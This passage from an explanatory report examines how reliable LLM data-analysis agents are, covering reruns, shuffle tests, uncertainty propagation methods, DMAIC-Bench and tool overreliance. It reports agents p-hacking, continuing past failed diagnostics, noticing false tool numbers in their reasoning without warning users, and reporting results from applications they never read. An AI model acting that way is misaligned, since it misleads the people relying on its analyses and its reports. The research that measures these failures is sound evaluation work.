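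In the other 169 studies, Claude reached the published conclusion 80% of the time, but its average effect was within 0.05 of the published one in only 24% of studies and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did somewhat better on effect size (34% and 31% within 0.05) and about the same on conclusions. So an agent's conclusion about whether an effect exists seems much more dependable than its estimate of the effect's size, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether a treatment is worth its cost.

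Removing the methods section from the paper left the figure at 24%, and supplying only the abstract lowered it to 22%. In the Moorfields study, by contrast, a finished plan mostly determined the choice of eyes. Published methods sections are presumably much less explicit than a plan written for an agent to carry out.

Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of these studies. Claude matched the published effect within 0.05 in 40% of them, and the human analysts in 28%. But the human analysts could choose their own methods, whereas Claude was given the paper and told to test its claim. Claude's effect sizes were moderately correlated with the published ones (0.46) and barely correlated with those of the human analysts (0.11). Its higher score may therefore come from following the paper more closely, and Holtdirk and colleagues warn against interpreting it as greater accuracy.

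### Agreement can hide a shared error

Reruns reveal only the errors that vary between runs. Suppose the correct risk is 0.40 but all five runs misread the diabetes entry and return 0.23. The between-analysis variance is then zero, the total standard deviation is only 0.03, and the five intervals agree perfectly on a range that excludes the correct answer. In general,

mean squared error = (shared error)² + variance

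and reruns provide an estimate of the variance alone.

Agreement between runs is strong evidence only if their mistakes are independent. If each run has a separate 10% chance of misreading the entry, all five will misread it about once in 100,000 times. But if the misreading depends on how the file is formatted, and 10% of files have a format that always causes it, all five runs will be wrong on 10% of files. The agent dropped the same 184 eyes in run after run, which looks more like the second case.

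Using several different LLMs helps, but less than it might seem. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that agents with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their agreement may not be independent support. Every run can also share an error in the statistical model. If all the agents fit a straight line to a curved relationship, their results will agree but be wrong.

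### Testing an agent on noise

One way to find a shared error is to give the agent a problem with a known answer. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* by shuffling each column of a dataset separately. This keeps every value but removes any relationship between the columns, so an agent looking for one should find nothing.

The researchers used 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each real dataset 100 times and shuffled versions another 100 times. Each time, they also made one change that shouldn't affect the answer. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped the names around, or told the agent that they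 expected a yes or a no.

They then applied two checks. In the Yes check, they tested whether the average score on the real data was reliably above 50, by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 100 scores. In the Overlap check, they compared the distribution of scores on the real data with the distribution on the shuffled data:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

The functions f_real and f_shuffled are smoothed curves of the two sets of scores, and OVL is the area shared by the regions under the two curves. OVL is 0 if the curves are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passed if its OVL was below 0.2.

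An agent that answered 70 to every question would pass the Yes check but fail the Overlap check, because it would also answer 70 on noise. An agent that answered 40 on the real data and 5 on noise would fail the Yes check but pass the Overlap check, because it found something in the data, but too little for a yes.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on student–teacher ratios in schools, passed the Yes check with an average score of 55.8 but failed the overlap check with an overlap of 0.28. A dataset on mortgage lending had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was only 0.10. The average alone would have made the school result look better supported than the mortgage result.

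In total, a yes was poorly supported in six of the 11 datasets, but in five of those six the agent's average answer was already no. Relying on a single run is risky because every dataset had at least one run that ended in a yes. About five runs were enough to settle the classification for most datasets, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more.

The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even in shuffled data. When Rewolinski and colleagues read those analyses, they found that the agent had misunderstood statistical significance in some, and in others had tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value.

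Asking for a confidence estimate worked badly, though it would take less computation than running an agent 200 times. The researchers had a second agent review each analysis and estimate how many of 100 slightly different reanalyses would give a more positive answer. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Between these estimates and the actual share of runs that gave a more positive answer, it was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. The estimates mostly fell between 30 and 70 whatever the true figure was.

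People's analyses also vary. In the red-card study, 29 human teams analysed the same data as the agent, and 76% of their reports supported a yes answer, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human conclusions were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's formed two clusters, near 70 and near 40. Some of the instability therefore comes from the question itself and would remain even with a perfect agent.

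Shuffling is limited because it destroys misleading relationships along with real ones. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug will be associated with death in the real records but not in the shuffled ones. An agent that concludes the drug kills people would pass both checks.

### Six stages that each work 95% of the time

Reruns treat the pipeline as a whole. Another approach is to estimate how often each stage works and multiply. If six stages are each correct 95% of the time,

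0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

so the whole pipeline would be correct about 74% of the time. This assumes that errors at different stages are independent and that no later stage repairs an earlier error.

Lin and colleagues show what can go wrong with a simple example. Suppose two steps both succeed when the same coin lands heads. Each succeeds half the time, and so does the pair, but multiplying gives 25%. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, each still succeeds half the time, but they never both succeed. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

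p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their successes. With two steps at 95%, this is 0.90 if they are independent, 0.93 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.95 if ρ is 1. For all six stages, the answer could be anywhere between 70%, if no two stages ever fail in the same run, and 95%, if all six always fail together.

To get the exact probability that every stage of a pipeline is correct, multiply each stage's probability of being correct given that all earlier stages were correct. Suppose the first stage is correct 95% of the time, and each of five later stages is correct 99% of the time when all earlier stages were correct. Every stage is then correct in 0.95 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 90% of runs. Each later stage can still be correct just 95% of the time overall, because it fails more often after an earlier mistake.

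Few studies have measured how errors cluster in real agents. Lin and colleagues found that errors tended to occur together in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Multiplying the separate success rates underestimated overall success for all but the shortest runs. In a second experiment, with chains of questions, they found a small correlation in only one of four conditions. So 74% may well be too pessimistic for a real pipeline, but it is hard to say by how much.

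Cui and Alexander observed an extreme case of stages failing together. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt when it wrote the whole analysis as one script, but none when it wrote a separate script for each step, because the second script always had the wrong file path and nothing after it could run. These failures were obvious, unlike silent errors.

### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

Success rates describe a pipeline on average, but a doctor wants to know about one particular run. SAUP, UProp and LProp are three of the methods that estimate a run's uncertainty from the agent's individual steps. Their developers tested them mostly on agents that look up information to answer a question, and measured the methods' performance with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

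**SAUP.** Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, wanted to catch agents that are confident at every step but wander off course. In one of their examples, an agent has to find out whether coffee helps with weight loss. It ends up checking whether weight-loss programmes recommend coffee, and wrongly concludes that coffee is an effective way to lose weight. SAUP works as follows:

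1. For each step, it calculates how improbable the LLM's own words were, on average, in its reasoning and its action. This is the step's uncertainty, U.
2. It measures how far the run has moved from the original question ("inquiry drift") and how far the agent's reasoning or action is from the information that came back ("inference gap").
3. It turns these distances into a weight, W. The simple version adds them. The learned version uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers from the sequence of distances whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course.
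4. It combines all N steps into one score:

U_agent = √((1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²)

Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. With equal weights of 1, the score is 0.24. If the agent drifts at the second step and its weight rises to 3, the score becomes 0.40, even though the uncertainty in the LLM's word choices hasn't changed.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, SAUP had an AUROC of 0.783 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 0.610 for the best existing method that Zhao and colleagues tried. With GPT-4o on the HotpotQA question set, the improvement was negligible (0.778 against 0.772), and an unweighted combination of the steps did slightly better than either. SAUP needs the probabilities that the LLM gave its words. The learned version also needs past runs labelled by hand, though the simple version was nearly as good in most of the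 tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* adapts SAUP to agents that write and repair software, which are closer to the pipelines discussed here.

**UProp.** The method in *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) rests on the same law as the five readmission estimates. The conditioning variable is now the LLM's earlier decisions instead of its whole analysis:

Var(yₜ) = E[Var(yₜ | earlier decisions)] + Var(E[yₜ | earlier decisions])

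Here yₜ is the decision at step t. The average variance with the earlier decisions fixed is the intrinsic uncertainty, which belongs to the step itself. The variance that the earlier decisions cause is the inherited uncertainty, which Duan and colleagues call "extrinsic". An agent's decisions are pieces of text, so UProp replaces variance with entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible decisions. The procedure is:

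1. Sample ten possible decisions for the first step, pick one at random according to its probability, and keep the rest for comparison.
2. Continue from that decision, sample ten possibilities for the next step, and so on until the agent gives an answer.
3. Repeat the whole run ten times.
4. Calculate each step's intrinsic uncertainty from the probabilities of its sampled decisions.
5. Estimate its inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives at earlier steps differed. An earlier step with ten nearly identical alternatives adds almost nothing.
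6. Add the two, adjust for the number of steps, and average over the ten runs.

A five-step task therefore needs about 500 sampled decisions. UProp needs the LLM's word probabilities but no labelled runs. On a set of tasks carried out on a Linux computer, its AUROC averaged 0.771 over five LLMs, compared with 0.748 for the best existing method. On StrategyQA the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. When Duan and colleagues left out inherited uncertainty on the Linux tasks, the AUROC fell by 4 to 7 percentage points, so earlier steps seem to contain useful information about whether the final answer is wrong.

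**LProp.** SAUP and UProp produce a score that can warn a user about an answer, but they don't change the answer when new evidence arrives. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, keep several competing answers open so that later evidence can do so:

1. The agent's first step produces a list of candidate answers. Each has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each also has a compressed piece of the LLM's hidden state, which is the set of numbers inside the network as it processes the text.
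2. The next step receives this list but not the original private evidence.
3. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network calculates a change Δ for each answer, and LProp multiplies the answer's old weight by e^Δ.
4. LProp rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. It chooses the answer with the largest weight and reports 1 minus that weight as the uncertainty.

Suppose "no" has a weight of 0.6 and "yes" has 0.4. New evidence gives "yes" a Δ of 1 and leaves "no" unchanged. The weight of "yes" becomes 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 before rescaling and 0.64 after. The answer changes to "yes", with an uncertainty of 0.36.

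Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two small LLMs on four question sets. LProp had the best AUROC and the most accurate answers in all eight combinations, and processed on average 71% fewer tokens than UProp. However, it needs access to the LLM's hidden states, which companies don't usually provide for their closed models, and its network may need retraining for each new LLM.

| | SAUP | UProp | LProp |
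|---|---|---|---|
| What it carries forward | A weighted score from every step | Intrinsic and inherited uncertainty | Competing answers and their weights |
| Access it needs | Word probabilities; labelled runs for the learned version | Word probabilities; about 100 samples per step | Hidden states; training data |
| AUROC in its developers' tests | 0.63–0.81 | 0.54–0.81 | 0.62–0.85 |

These ranges come from different LLMs and tasks, so they don't show which method is best. Results also seem to depend heavily on the set-up. SAUP's developers reported AUROCs of about 0.8 on StrategyQA, but when Shi and colleagues tested it on questions from the same set, it scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing. They split each question between an agent that sees some private evidence and another that receives its conclusions, and trained LProp for that arrangement. A hospital would have to test any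 of these methods on its own pipeline before relying on it.

A hospital that uses a closed commercial LLM may not be able to use SAUP or UProp. According to Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, both are impractical when the provider returns only text, and the realistic option is to ask the agent how sure it is. At each step, Matsnev's agents give one number for their confidence in the action and another for how likely it is that the user's request leaves out something important. If the second number is high, the agent asks the user for clarification. In tests on household tasks where half the requests were incomplete, this method scored 73% higher than one with a single confidence number on a combined measure of asking when necessary and only then. If a doctor typed only "Will this patient be readmitted?", an agent like this might ask for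 the time window.

Stated confidence is a weak guide to whether the final result is right. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, it did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

### Combining the LLM's uncertainty with the model's interval

SAUP, UProp and LProp measure the LLM's uncertainty but not the statistical model's. The two patients from earlier both have an estimated risk of 0.40, but one has a narrow interval and the other a wide one. If an agent calls the same fixed calculator for both and is equally sure of every step, SAUP could give both runs the same score, because it uses the probabilities of the LLM's words and the distances between pieces of text. The wider interval would affect the score only if the calculator printed it and the LLM wrote something different as a result.

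UProp has the same gap by design, because Duan and colleagues assume that the same decisions always return the same information. A fixed calculator meets this assumption because the same inputs always give 0.40, but the 0.40 is still an uncertain estimate. LProp's result can change with new text, including a printed interval, but that result is the probability that an answer is right, not a range for a patient's risk.

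Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that most methods help an agent decide whether to call a tool but do not deal with uncertainty in what the tool returns. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the uncertainty of "heterogeneous entities" as one of four open technical challenges.

The LLM's uncertainty and the statistical model's uncertainty can't simply be added. An LLM uncertainty of 0.10 might mean a 10% chance that the agent chose the wrong calculator, while a standard error of 0.03 is in units of readmission risk. Xia and colleagues suggest recording what each signal of uncertainty is about and whose uncertainty it expresses. Without that record, a doctor who reads "90% confident" can't tell whether it refers to the choice of calculator or to the patient.

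The law of total variance can combine the statistical model's uncertainty with the uncertainty from the LLM's choice of analysis. It requires an estimate, a standard error and a probability for each plausible analysis. The statistical model gives the estimate and standard error, and the share of repeated runs that choose an analysis gives its probability. Weights like LProp's might provide these probabilities with less computation if they were well calibrated. For example, if one analysis has a weight of 0.7 and an estimate of 0.40, the other has a weight of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.23, and each has a standard error of 0.03, the combined estimate is 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.08. But Shi and colleagues tested their weights on answers to quiz questions, and choosing between two analyses of hospital records may be much harder. SAUP and UProp scores are not probabilities of choosing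 an analysis, so they may be most useful here for flagging runs worth repeating.

Even this combined figure leaves out model error and any mistake that all the analyses share. To find those, the hospital would have to follow new patients and compare their predicted risks with how many of them return.

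## Do agents heed the warnings their own analyses produce?

Even a narrow interval is worthless if the measurements are bad enough or the data violate an assumption of the method. Diagnostics are meant to catch such problems. The agent in the Moorfields study didn't check the assumptions of its Cox model, but an agent can also run the right diagnostic, get a clear failure and carry on.

### A gauge that mostly measures itself

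Before a factory trusts its measurements, several people measure the same parts several times. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, apply a standard rule from the car industry to the results:

SV ≤ 0.30 and ndc ≥ 5

SV is the standard deviation of the measurement error divided by the standard deviation of all the measurements. The number of distinct categories, ndc, is roughly how many sizes the gauge can tell apart. It is usually calculated as 1.41 times the standard deviation of the parts' true sizes, divided by the standard deviation of the measurement error.

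Suppose a factory makes pins that must be within 0.5 mm of their intended length. Their true lengths have a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, but the gauge adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. The measurements then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.224 mm. SV is 0.89 and ndc is 0.7, so the gauge fails both tests.

An agent could still use these measurements to calculate a capability index, which is the width of the permitted range divided by six standard deviations, or 1.0 / (6 × 0.224) ≈ 0.75. An index below 1 means the process varies too much, so the factory might rebuild a machine that works well. Calculated from the true lengths, the index is 1.67. The agent's code and arithmetic are correct, but 80% of the variance comes from the gauge. Measuring more pins would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and any later comparison of two machines would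 use the same bad measurements. A hospital has a similar problem if two clerks who read the same notes often disagree about which patients have diabetes.

### Opposite decisions at the same point

DMAIC stands for Define, Measure, Analyze, Improve and Control, the five stages of a common method for improving industrial quality. Peng and colleagues wrote 97 tasks based on 15 industrial cases, eight of which follow the course of real projects. The data are artificial. Each agent gets a business question that names no statistical method, requests data one batch at a time, and submits a log of its analyses and a report for the plant's quality manager. In 49 of the tasks, the agent should at some point stop or switch to a different analysis.

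An agent that always stopped would do well at those points without understanding anything. The researchers therefore made several datasets for each case. At 40 decision points, at least one dataset passes the diagnostic and at least one fails it, so the agent has to continue when the dataset passes and stop when it fails.

The September 2026 test covered 13 models from six companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On the first attempt, agents chose correctly in 92% of the matched decisions where continuing was justified (95% interval 86% to 97%), but in only 19% of those where it was not (8% to 30%). No model chose correctly in more than 25% of the decisions where it should have stopped or switched. The best models handled every dataset correctly at only 7 of the 40 decision points.

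One case concerns circuit boards that inspectors accept or reject by eye. The factory wants to know whether it rejects more than 2% of them. First, three inspectors each judge 20 boards twice, and the agent compares their answers with a key using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Every inspector must score at least 0.60. Otherwise, the factory rewrites its criteria and retests the inspectors.

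In one dataset, the lowest kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.94 after the criteria are rewritten. GPT-6 Astra correctly continued, calculated a reject rate of 3.11%, and found that one machine head had more rejects than the other. In another dataset, the lowest kappa rises only from 0.46 to 0.55, so the project should end. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the new criteria "did not validate measurement", then ran four more analyses. One gave a reject rate of 1.25%, which appears to meet the 2% limit. But the inspectors had disagreed with the key on 21% of their judgments, so nobody can tell how many boards are faulty. All 13 models continued past the failed test in this dataset.

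Agents didn't always have a correct warning to ignore. The 13 models made 548 wrong decisions where they should have stopped or switched:

| What the agent had done about the diagnostic | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Reported the correct result | 201 |
| Reported a wrong value | 111 |
| Reported a value that implied it could continue | 101 |
| Not computed it | 82 |
| Not reported a value that the rule needed | 51 |
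| Reported a value that the scorer couldn't verify | 2 |

When agents had reported the correct diagnostic, they stopped or switched properly in 71 of 272 decisions (26%), only a little better than the 19% overall. In 174 of the other 201, the agent's log lists the diagnostic before the analysis it ruled out. This doesn't prove that the agent had read the result in time, because one script can compute both. The circuit-board transcript is clearer, since GPT-6 Astra described the failure before it ran the later analyses.

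Switching to another method was especially rare. A capability index assumes a stable process, because an unstable one has no single spread to estimate. In 18 tasks the process was unstable, so the agent should have looked for the cause instead of calculating an index. Agents completed the correct analysis in 6 of 234 attempts and calculated capability indices anyway in 216.

Agents also did unnecessary work after a test of an improvement succeeded. At two points, success should have let the project move on, but in 23 of 39 such decisions the agent went back and ran an analysis meant for a failed test. Agents seem inclined to run whatever analysis is available, whether or not it advances the project.

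### Computing a figure without using it

The 19% comes from a strict rule that counts an error whenever an agent runs an analysis the diagnostic ruled out, even if the report rejects the result. A manager who read GPT-6 Astra's report on the circuit boards would not have been misled, because it began with advice not to certify the reject rate and described its index as "not a capability certification".

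Three experts in industrial quality reviewed the reports from 60 decisions by 11 of the agents, without knowing which agent had made each decision. Continuing was wrong in 40 of the decisions and right in 20. After weighting the sample to match the full set of decisions, Peng and colleagues estimate that at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or switched (31% to 61%), the report stated a conclusion or recommended an action that the failed diagnostic ruled out. Of the 32 sampled decisions that the scorer had marked wrong, 17 led to such a report. In the other 15, the agent withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

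The gap between the two kinds of decision depends heavily on what counts as an error:

| What counts as correct | Should stop or switch | Should continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs no ruled-out analysis | 17% | 90% |
| The same, but forgiving extra work that the experts accepted | 55% | 100% |
| The experts consider the decision itself correct | 50% | 75% |

Some of the bad reports may also reflect a general tendency to claim too much. Even in cases where the agent was right to continue, the experts found that 30% of reports went beyond the evidence.

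There are good reasons not to count the calculation alone as an error. The circuit-board instructions asked how the reject rate compared with the limit, so an agent that gave the figure with a clear warning arguably followed them. The rules are also stricter than normal practice. Only 16 of Peng and colleagues' 63 gauge studies from real projects applied the rule about distinct categories. In one DMAIC-Bench task the gauge had an ndc of 4.82, and two of the three experts thought this close enough to 5 to allow a rough analysis.

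Agents can drop the warning about a figure when they use it later in a report. One agent calculated a capability index of 0.60 and warned that the process was too unstable for it to mean much, but then presented 0.60 in its summary as a finding about performance. Another agent calculated an index of 2.252137 while the measurement error was still unresolved, and later told the factory to keep the index at or above that number.

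Peng and colleagues traced such figures through the 40 reports on decisions where continuing was wrong. In 30 reports, the agent had made a further calculation that the researchers could follow, and in 25 the result reappeared in another section. In 13 of those 25, the result was used to support a conclusion or action that the evidence didn't justify. These counts are rough because the researchers traced the figures only once, with help from OpenAI's Codex and no independent check.

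Whether the calculation matters probably depends on how the number is used. If a person reads the whole report, a clear warning may be enough. But if a hospital's software automatically phones every patient with a risk above 0.30, the warning won't affect who gets called, so the agent shouldn't produce the number at all. Peng and colleagues plan to score the calculation and its use separately in their next version.

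### Telling agents that they may stop

An agent might continue past a failed condition because it thinks an unfinished project will count as a failure. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding a paragraph stating that stopping there was a complete answer and that continuing would earn nothing.

GPT-6 Astra went from 23% to 79% correct where it should have stopped or switched, but fell from 82% to 67% where it should have continued. (The 82% covers all 248 such decisions, including those with no matching dataset.) It made about 29 more correct decisions of the first kind and nearly 40 fewer of the second, though one premature stop can account for several of those losses because the agent never reaches the later decisions. If the benchmark's mix of decisions were typical, the permission would be worthwhile only when wrongly continuing did at least a third more harm than wrongly giving up.

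Not every model showed the trade-off. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 17% to 44% without doing worse where it should have continued, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 23%. Twelve of the 13 models remained below 50%, so a bias toward finishing the work can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then tested GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 32 paired tasks with several different instructions. One explicitly told the agent not to run an analysis if its condition had failed. Another added an automatic check, in which the agent entered its diagnostic results and the software reported whether each condition held.

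| Instruction | GPT-6 Astra: should stop or switch | GPT-6 Astra: should continue | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: should stop or switch | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: should continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 81% | 19% | 78% |
| Permission to stop | 70% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Stated rule | 33% | 40% | 44% | 77% |
| Stated rule and automatic check | 47% | 50% | 49% | 81% |

The stated rule helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro with almost no downside, but it made GPT-6 Astra abandon many valid analyses. Even with software that reported each failed condition, both models were wrong about half the time when they should have stopped or switched. A hospital should retest an instruction that works for one LLM before using it with another, and the test should include cases where continuing is right.

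Withholding data is a firmer control, but it works only in some cases. The benchmark's software can withhold the next batch until the agent declares that a condition holds, though it doesn't verify the declaration. Withholding is impossible when the diagnostic uses the same data as the analysis it rules out, as a process stability check does with a capability analysis. Many medical analyses have this problem. For example, someone who tests the assumptions of a Cox model already has all the records needed to report its hazard ratios.

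Agents did much better in a small extension to genetics, with 16 tasks and three OpenAI models. The instructions stated each rule and the consequence of failing it, and the agents were right in 62 of the 72 decisions where they should have stopped. One rule concerned studies that compare the genes of people with and without a disease. If the two groups have entirely separate ancestry, a genetic difference between them may have nothing to do with the disease. The agents stopped in 4 of 6 such decisions on their first attempts when the instructions spelled out the consequence, and in none of the 6 when the instructions gave only the numerical thresholds. The genetics tasks differed from the industrial ones in other ways too, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the 19% is not a fixed property of these models, and writing down what a failed test rules out takes little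 effort.

### When a tool returns a wrong number

A diagnostic warns an agent explicitly, but when a tool returns a wrong number, the agent may have to notice the problem itself. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models and three tools: web search, a second LLM that summarised documents, and a program that ran the agent's code. They secretly altered each tool's output and counted how often the agent repeated the false content in its final answer.

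The code tool is closest to a statistical pipeline. In 300 arithmetic problems, the researchers multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems they also reversed the sign. On average, agents gave the false number in 35.5% of runs, and in 33.5% on problems that the same model had solved correctly without the tool. Agents accepted 56% of the false numbers with the right sign and 15% of those with the wrong sign, so they caught many of the obvious errors. For the other tools, the average acceptance rates for plausible false content were 68.0% for search and 40.1% for document summaries.

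In a comparison with six of the models, agents adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came in the user's message. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, since the instructions told agents with the tool to use it, while agents without it had to do the sum themselves.

Agents rarely told the user that anything was wrong. Among the search and code answers that repeated false content, 4.2% contained a warning. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of its search answers that repeated false content. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

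The agents had often noticed a problem. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-30B-Think in 355 runs where it repeated a plausible false number from the code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and included the correct answer in 73%, but the model never warned the user. Some of the conflicts may have been about rounding or formatting, although that wouldn't explain why the correct answer appeared so often. The DMAIC-Bench agents disclosed problems more readily, perhaps because they had to write a report that included its limitations, while Yang and colleagues' search and code agents had to end with a short answer.

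An agent can disclose a problem and still fail to act on it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent that told the user a required word-counting tool was missing, then completed the later steps anyway. In another case, two models lost access to the tool that read applications for financial aid. They used other tools and reported the results as if they had read the applications.

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies on six models. Telling an agent to verify suspicious results with another tool call reduced its use of the code tool's false numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. Telling it to compare results with what it already knew worked about as well for code (31.2%), but made agents less accurate with correct search results and summaries. Telling it to disclose conflicts had little effect on code (38.6%). These rates measure how often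 agents repeated false content, not how often they warned the user, so the disclosure instruction may have been more useful than its rate suggests.

Other remedies helped less. Labelling search results as having low reliability reduced the use of false content from 75.4% to 70.3%. Extra training reduced it by at most about 6 percentage points and sometimes increased it. The researchers could tell correct results from false ones almost perfectly by looking at the internal activity of the three LLMs they examined, even when the agent accepted both. But when they altered that activity to make the agents more suspicious, accuracy improved only slightly, and strong alterations made the agents perform worse even when the results were correct.

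These agents could often do the arithmetic themselves and compare their result with the tool's answer. An LLM usually has no such check on a model fitted to thousands of patient records. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) comes closer to that situation by letting agents consult a graph neural network, a predictive model that classifies items partly by the links between them. The agents adopted nearly all of its predictions, and the stronger LLMs did so more than the weaker ones, even when they could have found a better answer without it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger LLMs were generally somewhat harder to mislead, though not with every tool. A hospital therefore can't assume that a more capable LLM will be better at questioning a risk calculator.

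## Do the words match the probabilities?

Suppose an agent has acted on every warning and the readmission model has returned a sound estimate of 0.40. The agent still has to report the estimate to the doctor, and it may write "unlikely" or "quite possible" instead of the number. Researchers call this step verbalization. The LLM may choose a word that doesn't fit the number, or the doctor may misunderstand a suitable word.

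### A scale for probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a fixed scale for such words. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
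| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". The boundaries are also fuzzy, so nothing important should depend on whether a risk is 32% or 34%.

On this scale, the correct readmission risk of 0.40 is "about as likely as not", and only the incorrect 0.23 is "unlikely".

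The scale may be too coarse for some hospital decisions. Patients with risks of 0.12 and 0.31 are both "unlikely" to return, but a hospital that phones everyone above 0.30 would call only the second. In the Swedish heart-failure study, the threshold for home care was 0.24, so "unlikely to die within a year" would describe patients both above and below it.

A single word also leaves out the interval. One of the two patients with a risk of 0.40 has an interval from 0.37 to 0.43, which falls within "about as likely as not". The other patient's interval, from 0.15 to 0.70, also includes values that count as "unlikely" and "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. The IPCC has a separate scale of "confidence", from very low to very high, for the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees, and readers should not interpret it as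 a probability. When authors have enough information to give a probability range, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer the range to the word.

### How people interpret the words

Most readers don't know the IPCC's definitions of its probability terms. Researchers asked about 10,000 people in 24 countries what the terms meant. Only 27% interpreted them as the IPCC does, according to FERN's news report on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%, although the IPCC uses it for 90% or more, according to a summary from Fordham University.

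Readers also disagree about what "unlikely" means. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, asked people in the UK what probability the word conveyed. The average was 19% in one experiment and 24% in another, with standard deviations of 13 and 17 percentage points. In the second experiment, readers one standard deviation above and below the average would take "unlikely" to mean 41% and 7% respectively. Some doctors would therefore accept "unlikely" as a description of 0.40, while others would take it to mean that the patient was almost safe.

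Two phrases can convey similar probabilities but draw attention to different outcomes. Juanchich and colleagues had participants complete sentences such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because …". In the second experiment, 97% gave a reason why the event would not happen, compared with only 20% when the sentence began "There is a small possibility". "Unlikely" was the more reassuring phrase, even though its average interpretation was slightly higher (24%, versus 19% for "a small possibility"). In an earlier experiment that they cite, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". A doctor might be quicker to book a follow-up visit after reading "there is a small chance of readmission" than after reading "readmission is unlikely".

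### A test with simulated predictions

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether LLMs could choose suitable words for the output of a statistical model. They simulated that output with beta distributions, which are curves that spread probability over the values from 0 to 1. Each curve had a mode m, its highest point, and a size k, which works like the number of past cases behind the estimate. A larger k gives a narrower curve. The two usual parameters of the distribution are

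α = m(k − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1

The test had five steps:

1. Choose one of ten modes, from 0.05 to 0.95, and one of ten sizes, from 50 to 950.
2. Draw 100 values from that distribution and put them in a prompt.
3. Describe what the values predict. The six contexts were floods, cancer, a severe drug reaction, gambling, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights.
4. Ask the LLM to pick one of the IPCC's seven terms for the likelihood of the event, and one of seven terms for the uncertainty of the prediction, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".
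5. Repeat each prompt ten times at each of ten temperature settings.

The researchers' consistency score measured whether an LLM gave the same word every time it was given the same prompt. Their calibration score measured whether the LLM used stronger words for larger numbers. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| LLM | Likelihood: calibration | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency |
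|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
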